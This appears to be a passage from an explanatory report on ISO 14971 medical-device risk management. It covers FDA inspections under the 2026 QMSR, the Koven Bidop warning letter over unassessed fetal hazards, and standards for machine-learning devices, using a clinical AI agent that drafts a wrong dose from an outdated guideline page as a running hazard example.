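The explanatory annex of ISO 14971 lists "unidentified hazards" as one form of incompleteness, alongside unassessed risks and ineffective controls. Its remedy is traceability, the ability to follow each hazard through the file. This helps with unassessed risks and ineffective controls, but not with unidentified hazards, because a trace has to start from a hazard that someone has identified.

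The manufacturer has a better chance of finding missing hazards after release. ISO 14971 requires it to collect information from users, suppliers and public sources, and to consider whether it needs to review information about similar products too. It must then look for hazards and hazardous situations that it had not recognised. If it finds something relevant to safety, it must review the file and evaluate the effect on its earlier risk management work. After a report of an outdated guideline, the maker of the clinical agent should add row 14 and find out why its original search missed the problem. The search may have missed other hazards for the same reason, such as an outdated list of allergies.

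ISO/TR 24971 advises against adding up individual risks, because the harms differ in severity and some probabilities are unknown. Instead, experts judge the combined remaining risk against the device's benefits. Without a total, a manufacturer can't easily leave a margin for missed hazards, as the wholesaler might under UL 4600.

### How US inspectors use the file

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) new Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It relies on ISO 13485, a quality standard whose clause 7.1 requires manufacturers to document their risk management. FDA investigators stopped using their previous inspection technique the same day, according to the agency's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Compliance Programs* (2026).

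The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* (2026), from a consultancy independent of the agency, describes the new method. Before a visit, investigators look for risks in complaints, adverse event reports and recall records. During the visit, they use the manufacturer's risk documents to understand those risks and decide what else to examine. If the documents are incomplete, investigators may record a violation and try to reconstruct the risks from other records. Investigators therefore check the risk file against past incidents that the manufacturer did not select.

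The lawyers Mullen and Petrikovsky (2026) report in *The QMSR is Here* that risk management quickly became the most common subject of inspection citations, accounting for more than 20% of them. The first warning letter under the new rules went to Linemaster, which makes foot pedals for medical lasers. Its written procedure did not specify who carried out risk management, when to update the documents or how to use complaints and recalls. An inspector can find faults like these without knowing anything about a particular hazard.

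### Fetal monitors with no risks to the fetus

The second letter, FDA's *Koven Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 734643* (21 July 2026), concerned missing hazards. It followed a February inspection of a Missouri company that sells Doppler devices, which use ultrasound to detect blood flow or a heartbeat. The labels or instructions for two of them, the Bidop 3 and the Bidop 7, covered listening to a fetal heart, but neither device's risk report evaluated any risk to the fetus.

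The FDA listed hazards that the reports should have covered. Ultrasound can heat tissue, and fetal tissue is more vulnerable than an adult's. A user might also mistake the mother's heartbeat for the fetus's and miss signs of distress, which could lead to the fetus's death. Failing to detect a healthy heartbeat could cause anxiety and unnecessary treatment.

The two omissions arose differently. FDA cleared the Bidop 3 in 1996 for other uses. The contract manufacturer later added fetal use, but Koven could not identify when. In September 2025, Koven added the new use to the risk report but not its hazards. The Bidop 7's cleared use already included displaying fetal heart rate. Its risk report dated from February 2020, so the gap had lasted six years by the time of the inspection. FDA cleared the device in January 2021, eleven months after the date on the report, so clearance was not evidence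 that the hazard list was complete.

A review under clause 7.6 would not necessarily have caught either omission, because Koven could have dealt with every situation in its reports. The earlier step of documenting intended use should have caught both, because it includes the patient population, and FDA considered the fetus the primary patient for these devices.

Koven told customers to stop using fetal probes with the Bidop 3, and a recall was still under way when FDA sent the letter. The company also reviewed the Bidop 7's risk file but did not send FDA supporting documents. FDA said it could not yet determine whether the response was adequate, and warned that failure to correct the violations could lead to seizure, an injunction or fines. The letter does not report that any fetus was harmed. According to The FDA Group, warning letters are advisory, so these are the agency's allegations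 rather than a final ruling.

The Bidop 3 is a useful precedent for agents because a supplier changed the product's intended use and the hazard list was not updated to match. The clinical agent's risk file would have the same problem if an update let the agent draft orders for children while the file still covered only adults.

Koven had also made it harder to find hazards it had missed. The investigator reviewed 29 forms for returned devices, and 13 of them described device failures that Koven had not evaluated as complaints.

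### Guidance for machine learning and generative AI

AAMI 34971 gives manufacturers more specific guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) first published it in 2022. FDA recognised it in January 2023, making it the first AI-focused document on the agency's list of recognised standards, according to Exponent's *Evolving guidance documents & industry support focus on risk management* (2023).

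The updated edition, AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), covers data management, bias, training, evaluation and security. Its Annex B contains examples that correspond to ISO 14971's tables of hazards, events and harms, so a manufacturer can add the examples to an existing risk file without changing its structure.

An international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, reached the publication stage in November 2025. ISO (2025) says AI devices differ from others in that they learn from data, they can act with some autonomy, and people may struggle to understand how they reach their conclusions. The final draft mentions generative AI and has annexes on hazards and autonomy. It leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged.

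The risks named in the draft's scope mostly concern how developers build, train and test a model. The wrong dose in row 14 comes from a page that the agent reads after release, so a manufacturer could test its training data thoroughly and still miss this hazard. As well as following this guidance, the manufacturer would need to search for paths through the agent's tools.

The draft also warns that general AI standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 define "risk" differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A hospital that copied the manufacturer's rows into its own business register would have to add business risks such as the cost of an outage, because ISO 14971 does not cover them.

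FDA has addressed generative AI mainly through its general approach to device software. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency recommends that manufacturers submit a risk assessment and pay attention to the risk that users lack information or misunderstand it. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, but such discussions only inform the agency and do not bind manufacturers. Neither the draft nor the meeting produced a list of hazards for tool-calling agents.

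US law exempts some clinical software from these device rules if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for each one. FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The clinical agent might not qualify, because it drafts an order as well as recommending one, and a doctor who sees only a society's name can't tell that the page behind it is out of date. If it did qualify, the device rules wouldn't require its maker to keep a risk file, and the hospital itself would have to look for the path to a wrong dose.
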